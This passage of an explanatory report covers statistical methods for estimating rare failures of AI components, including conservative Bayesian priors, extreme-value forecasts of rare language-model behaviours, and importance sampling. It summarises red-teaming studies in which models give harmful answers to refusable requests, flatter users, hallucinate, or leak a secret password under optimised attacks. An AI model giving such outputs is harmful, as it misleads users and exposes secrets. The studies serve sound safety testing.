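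Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the part of the prior that the assessor can defend. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that part, and the assessor reports the result for the least favourable one.

In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence t that the failure probability is at most e, and states no other prior belief about it. The component then completes n tests without a failure. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the failure probability is at most p, a less demanding limit than e.

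1. A component with failure probability x passes all n tests with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem weights the prior belief in each x by this number.
2. The favourable belief, t, lies somewhere between 0 and e. It gets the least support from a clean test if all of it lies at e, where its weight is t(1 − e)ⁿ.
3. The remaining belief, 1 − t, lies somewhere above e. Any of it between e and p would help the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above p.
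4. The components above p that are most likely to pass the tests are those only just above it. In the worst case, the remaining belief therefore has a weight of almost exactly (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The worst-case confidence in the bound p is the favourable weight divided by the total:

t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose e is one in 100,000, p is one in 10,000, and the assessor wants 95% confidence in p. The table gives the number of failure-free tests required.

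| Prior confidence in a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 |
| 0.7 | 23,300 |
| 0.5 | 32,700 |
| 0.1 | 57,100 |
| No prior (rule of three) | 30,000 |

In odds, 95% confidence is 19 to 1. Someone who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the tests only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Each clean test multiplies them by (1 − e)/(1 − p), or about 1.00009, so about 8,300 clean tests are enough.

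Someone who starts at 0.5 has even odds, so the tests must raise the odds by the whole factor of 19, which is close to the factor of 20 behind the rule of three. If the favourable half of the belief were in a component that never fails, about 29,400 tests without a failure would be enough. In the worst case, that half is in a component that fails once in 100,000 demands. Even a good component is then slightly less likely to complete a long run without a failure, so such a run is weaker evidence that the component is good, and the number of tests needed rises to 32,700.

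An assessor with some prior confidence in a component can need more tests than one who starts from a uniform prior. The uniform prior requires about 30,000 tests, even though it gives the component only a 0.01% chance in advance of meeting the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. That number is enough because the prior puts 99% of the probability on failure rates above one in a hundred, and a few hundred tests without a failure rule out nearly all of those. Conservative Bayesian inference puts all the doubt just above the limit, where testing takes longest to remove it. In this example, prior confidence reduces the testing only if it is above about 0.56. An assessor with less can still report the ordinary bound from 30,000 tests, but not as a probability that this component is good enough.

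The method has two other limits. The assessor can never claim a bound below e, however many tests the component passes, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower one. In this simple version, a single failure also reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because confidence that the failure probability is "at most e" is compatible with a belief that it is exactly zero, which one failure would refute.

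### What a prior does for the mileage

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. They supposed that a company had aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and asked how many miles its cars would need to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as humans. With prior confidence of 0.9 that the company had met its aim, the cars would need 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million needed without a prior. With prior confidence of 0.1, they would need 476 million.

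The same saving is possible at less extreme failure rates. An earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), includes an example of a vehicle for less demanding work, such as inspecting offshore rigs. If the target is one failure per 1,000 miles and there is 0.9 prior confidence that the true rate is ten times lower, the vehicle would need fewer than 1,000 miles without failure, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

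To allow for deaths during testing, Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car's failure rate could be lower than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because of events such as a burst tyre on a motorway. The results were much less encouraging. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with one death in the test, testing must cover 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with prior confidence of 0.9. For a limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, with 43 deaths in the test, the distances rise to 6.4 billion and 79 billion miles.

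By the same formula, a company that planned to drive 69 million miles and then had one death would need about 1.6 billion miles to support its original claim. In the worst case, all of the favourable belief is in a car so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence for the less safe car. The required mileage therefore depends partly on the floor, which has little to do with the car's software. This cautious approach adds so many miles that a company able to defend a more detailed prior would have good reason to use it.

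Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different measure. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is not the one that gives the highest expected failure rate or the lowest chance of a year without failures. An assessor who finds the worst-case prior for one of these measures and uses it for another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### What could justify a prior for a neural network

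The whole saving comes from the prior, so it is valid only if the assessor can justify the prior. Testing cannot provide that justification without losing the saving, because an ordinary 90% bound of one in 100,000 takes 230,000 clean tests, far more than the 30,000 that would prove the weaker claim directly.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues were thinking mainly of parts that do not learn, such as a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check the backup by conventional methods, and could learn from records of similar systems how often such checks had missed a dangerous fault. This evidence is a reason to trust the car as a whole, but it provides little information about the neural network that recognises pedestrians. A transcriber sold on its own may have no backup to provide such evidence.

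Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that an assessor can have a strong enough prior for the network itself. They argue that confidence in conventional engineering comes from understanding almost completely how the critical parts behave. A network's developers adjust millions or billions of numbers until it does well on examples, then hope it will do the same on similar inputs. Nobody can point to anything in the design that should make errors rare. They write that systems with learned components "may therefore be ineligible" for conservative Bayesian inference. In their other paper, they say that the methods left for such components, including random testing and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, give very low confidence.

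Another difficulty is that, according to Littlewood and Strigini, good engineering practice such as careful reviews and proofs makes it more likely that a program has no faults at all, but is not direct evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. A small conventional program might have no faults, but a speech transcriber makes mistakes every day, so the assessor would have to argue that its severe errors are extremely rare even though its other errors are common. No known training practice supports a figure for how rare they are, and Whisper's mixture of harmless and violent inventions is evidence against this argument.

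One source of prior evidence is the record of earlier models. If eight earlier models had all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would justify 0.9 confidence that the next would succeed. But a model counts as a success only if its severe errors are known to be rarer than one in 100,000, and few developers, if any, have that information. A service with ten million recordings a day processes enough of them to find out, but somebody would also have to notice the errors and report them, and most users never compare a transcript with its recording.

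The new model must also resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between conventional programs, and the problem seems worse for networks, since Wang's two models had identical error rates but differed greatly in how severe their errors were.

Developers can also offer evidence about how they built the network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for arguing that a learned sensor is safe. One branch covers real and simulated trials, and the other covers development, including whether the training data were adequate. Assessors attach specific doubts to each claim, such as a gap in the testing, and the developer must answer them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not produce a numerical level of confidence such as 0.9. Bloomfield and colleagues call converting these doubts into a level of confidence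 a research topic, and expect many assessments to stay qualitative.

The most direct reply is formal verification, which means proving that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range. In a common kind of network, each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Once a program fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that the program can check exactly. The program has to cover every combination of zero and non-zero units. There are about a million combinations for 20 units and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300, although a good program can discard most of them without checking each one.

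Suppose a small network receives the distance and speed of an obstacle and decides whether to brake. Engineers could try to prove that it obeys the rule "always brake when the obstacle is within ten metres". If they succeeded, e would be zero for that failure, and t would be their confidence that the proof was sound and the rule was right. Zhao and colleagues mention neural network verification as a possible source of prior confidence, and it could be a good one for a network like this.

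Formal proof is much less useful for the components most people are worried about. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such proofs have so far worked only for relatively simple systems, and not for the object detector of a self-driving car. Part of the problem is size, but it is also that nobody can write a rule that says which arrangements of pixels contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually instead prove that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer. A network can meet that standard even if it misses a pedestrian in the original image, as long as it also misses her in the altered ones. Speech transcription has the same problem, because there is no formula for what a patient said.

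Even where a proof is possible, its value as prior evidence depends on how often such proofs turn out to be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on this for conventional software.

An assessor who guesses the prior can end up far too confident. In the worked example, 8,300 clean tests raise a prior confidence of 90% to 95%. If the evidence justified a prior of only 50%, the worst-case confidence after the same tests is 68%, and the test results would not reveal the mistake. For the surgeries' limit of one false drug entry in 50,000 notes, a prior confidence of 90% in a rate ten times lower would cut the number of notes to be read from 150,000 to about 41,500 and save more than £1 million. A vendor therefore has a strong financial reason to claim such a prior, but at present has very little evidence for it.

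## The case for forecasting rare failures from the riskiest test inputs

The calculations so far count every passed test the same, however close the component came to failing. But a language model's output is partly random, and a transcript that led to a sound note in the test might lead to a dangerous one once in fifty attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that testers can measure such near misses and use the worst of them to forecast failures among far more inputs than they test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. If they are right, testers could use a thousand inputs to learn something about failures that appear only among a hundred thousand, without having to defend a prior about how the component was built.

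### What a passed test can hide

The method starts from the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model fails each time it answers a given input. Suppose two note-writing programs each pass 1,000 tests. The first program's riskiest transcript has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a false drug entry, and the second's has a 5% chance. The second program is more worrying, but the rule of three gives both the same bound.

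Many inputs seem to have a low but real probability of eliciting bad output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on 313 requests that models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

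Jones and colleagues measured p in three ways. The one that needs the least compute multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each word in one chosen wording of the bad output, which takes a single run. A variant uses the probability of only one telling word. The third samples many outputs and counts the bad ones, which is closer to what matters but takes far more compute.

### From ten scores to a forecast

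The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. One in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and 50% becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all inputs that would score higher than each. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
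4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in use. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The result is the elicitation probability p that one input in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p among n inputs.

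On this scale, a straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. Suppose p is at least one in a million for the riskiest 1% of inputs and at least one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. In base 10, −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast reduces it by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Share of inputs above the threshold | −log₁₀ p | Threshold for p | Source |
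|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 0.01% | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 0.001% | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Among 100,000 inputs, the riskiest would therefore have about a 1.7% chance of producing the failure each time. The failure probability per demand is much lower because it averages p over all inputs. If the line stayed straight throughout, that average would be about 1.3 in a million. A thousand ordinary tests would almost certainly produce no failures, and the 95% upper bound would then be 0.3%, more than 2,000 times the forecast.

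The forecast can be so much lower because it relies on the shape of the line. In this example, about 90% of the predicted failures come from inputs rarer than one in a thousand, most of which the testers have never seen.

### Why the line might be straight

The average of many independent values tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the values are spread. Extreme value theory has a similar result for the highest of many values, which tends towards one of three families of curves under fairly general conditions. In the Gumbel family, each equal step up in score divides the share of inputs above it by the same factor, so the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. For example, if one input in 100 scores above −2.6 and one in 1,000 above −2.2, about one in 10,000 will score above −1.8.

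The formula for a Gumbel curve with location μ and spread β shows the same thing:

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the inner term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is about ε for tiny ε, log S is close to −(x − μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theory does not guarantee that a model's scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy to training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Picking the riskiest of n inputs is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest that adding inputs might act like adding computing power to training. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the main evidence for it is how accurate its forecasts were.

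Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, which shallow measurements could miss, and the method could fail in the same way.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, and a model wrote 100,000 requests for each kind. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They compared the straight-line forecast with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the test inputs instead of only the riskiest.

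| Quantity forecast | Average error of the straight line, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| p of the riskiest input | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs with p above a high threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the misuse forecasts extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of them were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the tests of the riskiest input, 72% of forecasts were that close. If that 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Forecasts from the straight-line fit were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

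The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. Its average error of 1.3 powers of ten is a factor of about 20, so the true rate could easily exceed the surgeries' limit of one false drug entry per 50,000 notes even when the forecast is well below it.

A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions with one option that developers would not want the model to choose. The forecast of the model's highest probability of choosing that option was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 points compared with 18, when no test input had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

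None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and in all of them the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source. In real use, the inputs may differ from the test inputs, and there can be millions of times more of them. Jones and colleagues think the line could be extended to billions of inputs, but they found that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

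The forecasts may be more useful for deciding where to look for failures. In one experiment, a tester with a fixed budget had to choose between a model that could write many attacks and a better one that could write fewer. The forecast correctly identified the more effective model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100.

### Usually a little high, sometimes far too low

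Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the forecast's errors come from. One source usually makes the forecast too high, whatever the model. With 1,000 test inputs, the method places the highest score at the point that one input in 1,001 exceeds. That is the average share of inputs above the top score, but the line uses the logarithm of the share, which on average corresponds to about one in 1,800. The method misplaces the other nine scores by much less, so risk seems to rise faster among rare inputs than it really does, and the line overshoots.

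An abstract of what seems to be an earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as favouring safety. But the bias is not a dependable safety margin, because its size varies with the spread of the model's scores. Placing the points differently removes the bias, but not the random error from fitting a line to ten scores.

Other errors depend on the model. The forecast is too high if the scores climb more slowly than a straight line among rarer inputs, and too low if they climb faster. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set contains no example of a rare kind of input on which the model often fails.

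Suppose that one consultation in 5,000 involves a mother and baby seen together, and that the note-writing program puts the mother's drugs in the baby's record in 30% of them. A random test of 1,000 consultations has an 82% chance of including none of these. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary consultations, and they might fit a straight line perfectly and give a reassuring forecast. Yet mother-and-baby consultations alone would produce a false entry in one note per 17,000, three times the surgeries' limit. The ordinary bound of 0.3% from 1,000 clean notes would still be true, because the rule of three doesn't depend on any assumption about the kinds of input the sample missed.

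Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created this problem in an experiment in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts therefore usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. As expected, the forecasts from the test set tended to be too low.

The same thing happened with prompts from real users. The researchers took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times bigger. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only a third of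 cases, so the direction of the error seems to depend heavily on the inputs. Jones and colleagues produced all their requests for each topic by giving one model a single set of instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than what real users write.

### Training a model to fail predictably

No formula can forecast a model's rare failures from its behaviour on common inputs if the two are barely related. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They forecast the worst scores in the larger set from the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

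A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version of the method without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version therefore keeps only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

With this restriction, training cut the squared error of the password forecasts by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made leaks far less likely. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as it did with ordinary training for better performance. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half.

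These results are encouraging for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but they don't solve the problem of unknown kinds of failure. The large training sets contained the rare attacks and traps, and the researchers tested the models only on new examples of the same kinds. A developer who had never thought of joint visits by mothers and babies would need a training set large enough to include some by chance. The hospital that buys the program usually can't retrain it.

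### Why hallucination is a harder target

Jones and colleagues could usually measure p in one run because they had chosen the bad output in advance. But a hallucination has no fixed wording. The note-writing program could invent any of thousands of drugs and describe each in many ways, so a low probability for one wording is little evidence that the total probability of a hallucination is low.

For some hazards, a developer can still read the probability of failure directly from the model. If a transcript says that the patient's husband takes apixaban, the developer can check the probability that "apixaban" comes next after the heading "Current medication", which would wrongly list the drug as the patient's. For a silent recording, the probability that the transcriber invents text is one minus the probability that it writes nothing, although this includes harmless inventions as well as severe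 ones.

If an object detector always gives the same output for the same image, its elicitation probability for any image is either 0 or 1, so that probability can't show near misses. Testers would need another score, such as how far the detector's confidence in a real pedestrian was above the threshold below which it would ignore her. The method can use such scores, and in the grid experiment it used the amount of reward the agent lost on each layout.

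For most hallucinations, testers have to sample many outputs and check each one. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, but a program checked the outputs by searching for a keyword. If two doctors checked each note and each charged £5 per note, checking 100 notes from each of 1,000 transcripts would cost £1 million. For the same money, they could check one note from each of 100,000 transcripts. If they found no failures, the ordinary 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 3 in 100,000, and this bound doesn't assume a straight line.

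A hundred notes per transcript is also too few to measure a small p. In the worked example, only about one input in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000, so nearly every transcript would produce no failures and have no usable score. Testers could save money by stopping early on transcripts that look safe, since only the ten riskiest matter. They could also use importance sampling, which makes the failure more common and then corrects the count. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a related way to measure the probability of a single rare event, which complements forecasts of when failures will appear at scale.

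Even an accurate forecast is not an upper bound. If one input in n exceeds a threshold, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the next n inputs will exceed it. In the tests that favoured them, these forecasts were still too low about a third of the time, whereas a 95% bound would be too low at most 5% of the time. An added margin could account for the random error in the ten scores, but not for kinds of input that the test set lacks.

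### Evidence from factual errors

No published test of this forecast seems to cover factual errors, or medical notes and transcripts. Angell and colleagues came closest when they estimated how often two small models hallucinated on each of 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of the imaginary Pacific Tree Octopus. A third model judged the answers. The researchers chose such questions because ordinary ones would produce hallucinations too rarely for repeated sampling to check the estimates.

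The test of extreme-value forecasting covered only requests that models should refuse. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and predicted the worst case among 70% of the paraphrases from a random sample of the other 30%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy. The rest of the paraphrases were only 2.3 times as numerous as the sample, and nearly every request among them also had a paraphrase in the sample, so there was almost no chance that they included an unfamiliar kind of request.

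Wang's severity forecasts concerned factual errors, but they extrapolated from easy questions to hard ones rather than from few inputs to many. Most were too low, even though the curves for easy and hard questions had nearly the same average slope (0.92 and 0.96). The hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and there was no way to tell from the answers to the easy questions how many more to expect.

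## The case for making rare failures more frequent and correcting the count

Testers can change a test so that a rare failure happens often, count the failures, and correct the count for the change. This lets them observe the failures, whereas a forecast from near misses predicts failures that nobody has observed. Pollsters similarly interview extra members of a small group and give each of their answers less weight. Analysts in finance and manufacturing have used the method for decades, and researchers have recently adapted it to language models, in some cases for events as rare as one in a billion. It can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but only for failures that testers know how to make more common.

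### Importance sampling

Suppose that a note-writing program, given one particular transcript, lists the husband's apixaban as the patient's own drug once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 500 notes has about a 5% chance of showing the error even once. But suppose the testers also have an altered copy of the program that makes the same error in one note out of ten. In 500 notes from the copy, they find about 50 errors. Each is 1,000 times more common than in the original, so it counts as a thousandth of an error:

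50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001

This is importance sampling. In general, the estimate from n outputs is

(1/n) Σ f(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here f(y) is 1 if output y is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the original's probability of producing y, and q(y) is the altered copy's. Anyone with access to both models can calculate the weight, p(y)/q(y), exactly, because each model's probability for an output is the product of its probabilities for the successive words. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the copy can produce every failing output that the original can.

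In the example, the estimate has a typical error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 560,000 notes to be as precise. But this assumes that every failing note has the same weight, which is hard to achieve with long outputs because small differences in word probabilities multiply. If the original gives each word of a 100-word note 5% more probability than the copy does, the note's weight is about 130.

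A more serious problem arises when the copy makes some failures rarer. Suppose the original program also writes the patient's own drug at ten times the correct dose once in 10,000 attempts, but the altered copy does this only once in a million. The true failure probability is now two in 10,000. The chance that 500 notes from the copy include a dose error is only 0.05%, so the testers will almost certainly see only mix-ups with the husband's drug, about 50 of them, and report a failure probability of one in 10,000, half the true value. Their 95% interval will run from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, and the data will contain no sign that it is wrong.

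The formula is still correct on average. About one such test in 2,000 would include a dose error, which would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 20%. Averaged over many thousands of tests, these overestimates make up for the half that the other tests miss, but a developer runs only one test, which will almost certainly include no dose error.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced a similar error on purpose. They had a small model write children's stories and used two existing methods to make toxic stories more common. Then they widened the definition of toxic, which raised the true probability of a toxic story from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, and reused the same samples. Both methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on stories that met the narrower definition.

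### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting leaves the component as it is. It divides the path to a rare failure into stages, each fairly common once the previous one has happened, and multiplies their probabilities. For a simulated car crossing a junction, the stages could be distances to the nearest other vehicle:

| Stage | Runs | Runs that got there | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes within 5 metres | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
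| Comes within 2 metres, having come within 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Collides, having come within 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The estimated collision probability is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. Without splitting, 3,000 runs would have about a 3% chance of producing a collision.

For the second stage, testers save each of the ten runs at the moment it came within 5 metres, then restart it 100 times from that point with new random events. The 1,000 restarts share only ten beginnings, so they give less information than 1,000 separate runs. Splitting can also miss collisions in which the car keeps a safe distance until another car suddenly drops out of the perception module's output. If most collisions begin this way, the ten saved runs may include none of them.

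Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, applies the idea to text. The model generates many outputs a few words at a time. At each pause, the program sorts the unfinished outputs into groups by how likely each one seems to end in the failure. It copies outputs in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

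Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier. On one story prompt, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished story was also less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because a story's opening is a weak predictor of its ending. The best version grouped stories first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity score. It needed a little under half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

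The paper also ranks methods by how close they came to a reference value, with errors ranging from 1% to 73%. The reference for this prompt came from about 13 toxic stories among roughly a million, so it is uncertain by about 28%. The smaller differences in error are therefore very weak evidence that one method is more accurate than another.

Testers can also use splitting to search over prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer by its length or repetitiveness and moved in stages towards more extreme answers. The method needs only the model's replies, so the tests of length could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts were strings of randomly chosen words, and the paper describes its results as useful for comparing models under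 controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Wrong answers to easy questions

The study closest to the problem of confident errors is *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which examines how often models fail on arithmetic questions they nearly always get right. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or ten failures per million questions, compared with 1,000 per million at 99.9%.

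The test questions came from nine word problems in a school mathematics benchmark. Varying the names and numbers gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. One version asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has if he can juggle 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and two-sevenths of the golf balls are blue. A formula gives the correct answer to every version, so nobody has to grade the outputs by hand. The models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all fairly small.

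The model answered each version between 4 and 24 times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied. Voting removes most random slips, so the remaining failures are mainly mistakes that the model makes repeatedly. These failures were heavily concentrated. In the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. It repeatedly gave two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from versions with one part water, where it wrongly converted cups into teaspoons.

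Kim and colleagues used this pattern to choose the test questions:

1. Draw a batch of versions, with every name and number equally likely at first.
2. Collect the versions that the model got wrong.
3. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in them, moving a tenth of the way towards their share of the failures.
4. Repeat this for ten rounds.
5. Draw the final test mostly from the resulting distribution, but take 10% to 50% of it from the original one.
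6. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new probability.

The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible values, so it appears in about 3% of versions. If a tester raised that share to 82%, those versions would be about 25 times as common. To correct for this, the tester would count each failure among them as about 1/25 of a failure.

Drawing part of the test from the original distribution protects against the error in the two-failure example. If 10% of the test comes from that distribution, no version can be more than ten times rarer in the test than it was originally, so no weight can exceed 10. A kind of failure that the first ten rounds missed will still appear if the test is large enough.

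The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini with 16 votes per question on a problem about harvesting fruit. No other combination of model and problem saved more than a factor of about 17. Most savings were between 1.2 and 10, and a few tests saved nothing. Savings tended to grow with the number of votes, because voting concentrates the failures. For Qwen on a problem about a fish, the factor rose from 3.7 with 4 votes to 16.4 with 16 votes.

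The failure rates show how much reliability can vary between models and between tasks. These are for 16 votes per question:

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a fish | 0.061% | 0.025% | 0.033% |
| Rolling a die | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Popping popcorn | 4.5% | 0.37% | 2.6% |
| Harvesting fruit | 0.31% | None found | 0.095% |
| Juggling balls | 0.11% | 0.052% | None found |
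| Filling trays | None found | 0.16% | None found |

On the fish problem, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, yet Qwen fails about 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Qwen has the highest failure rate on five of these six problems, but it made no mistakes on the sixth, where gpt-oss-20b failed about once in 600 questions. A model's low failure rate on one easy task is therefore weak evidence about its failure rate on another.

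None of the measured error rates above zero reaches five nines, and the lowest, 0.017%, is 17 times the five-nines level. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. That bound is correct at 99% confidence for a million independent tests without failure, but the study appears to have drawn its votes repeatedly from a stored set of answers to about 100,000 versions. Drawing the same answers again adds no evidence, so the true bound is probably higher.

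The 99% confidence intervals may also be unreliable, because they rely on a bell-curve approximation that can fail when a few large weights dominate. Kim and colleagues checked the intervals by repeating each test 100 times against a known failure rate, and counted savings only for settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained that rate. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a developer who doesn't know the true rate could not tell which settings to discard.

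The same procedure could suit part of a medical test suite. Testers could write a consultation with blanks for the drug, the dose, the person who takes it and the length of a pause, and calculate the weights from how often each value occurs in real consultations. They would know the correct entry in advance. They would then find, for example, that the program often confuses a particular pair of drug names. The method would work less well if failures depended on unusual combinations, because it adjusts each blank separately. It also would not test consultations that do not fit the template.

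### Many outputs from one input

Two other studies from 2026 keep the input fixed and use altered copies of the model to make rare outputs more common. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of harmful, flattering or hallucinated answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the chance that a chosen word or combination of words would appear in the output. The table compares both studies with Liu and colleagues' splitting method.

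| Study | What testers need | What the researchers checked it against | Saving over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights and a judge for finished answers | 10,000 ordinary answers per question | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | The model's weights and a signal that tends to rise with the failure | Precise reference values, down to one in a billion | More than 800 times less computing, for single words with probabilities of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
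| Liu and colleagues | The model's activations and a score for unfinished text | About a million stories, or 10,000 answers from larger models | About half the samples, at best, on the story prompt above |

Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. On their leading questions about hallucination, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was smaller than for flattery because the models hallucinated more often than they flattered.

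The checks are weak for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 ordinary answers, and the main comparison left out questions for which the failure never appeared. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, and no independent count supports them.

A precise estimate for one input may also be little help in predicting the risk for another. In Angell and colleagues' test of paraphrases, rewording a question often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. A transcript of a consultation can vary in many more ways than a one-line question.

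Yang and colleagues have the strongest evidence at very low probabilities because they measured the chance of single words appearing. At every step, a language model gives a probability to each word it might write next. Adding up a word's probabilities along ordinary outputs gives an accurate value for the chance that it will appear, even if it never does. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion outputs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

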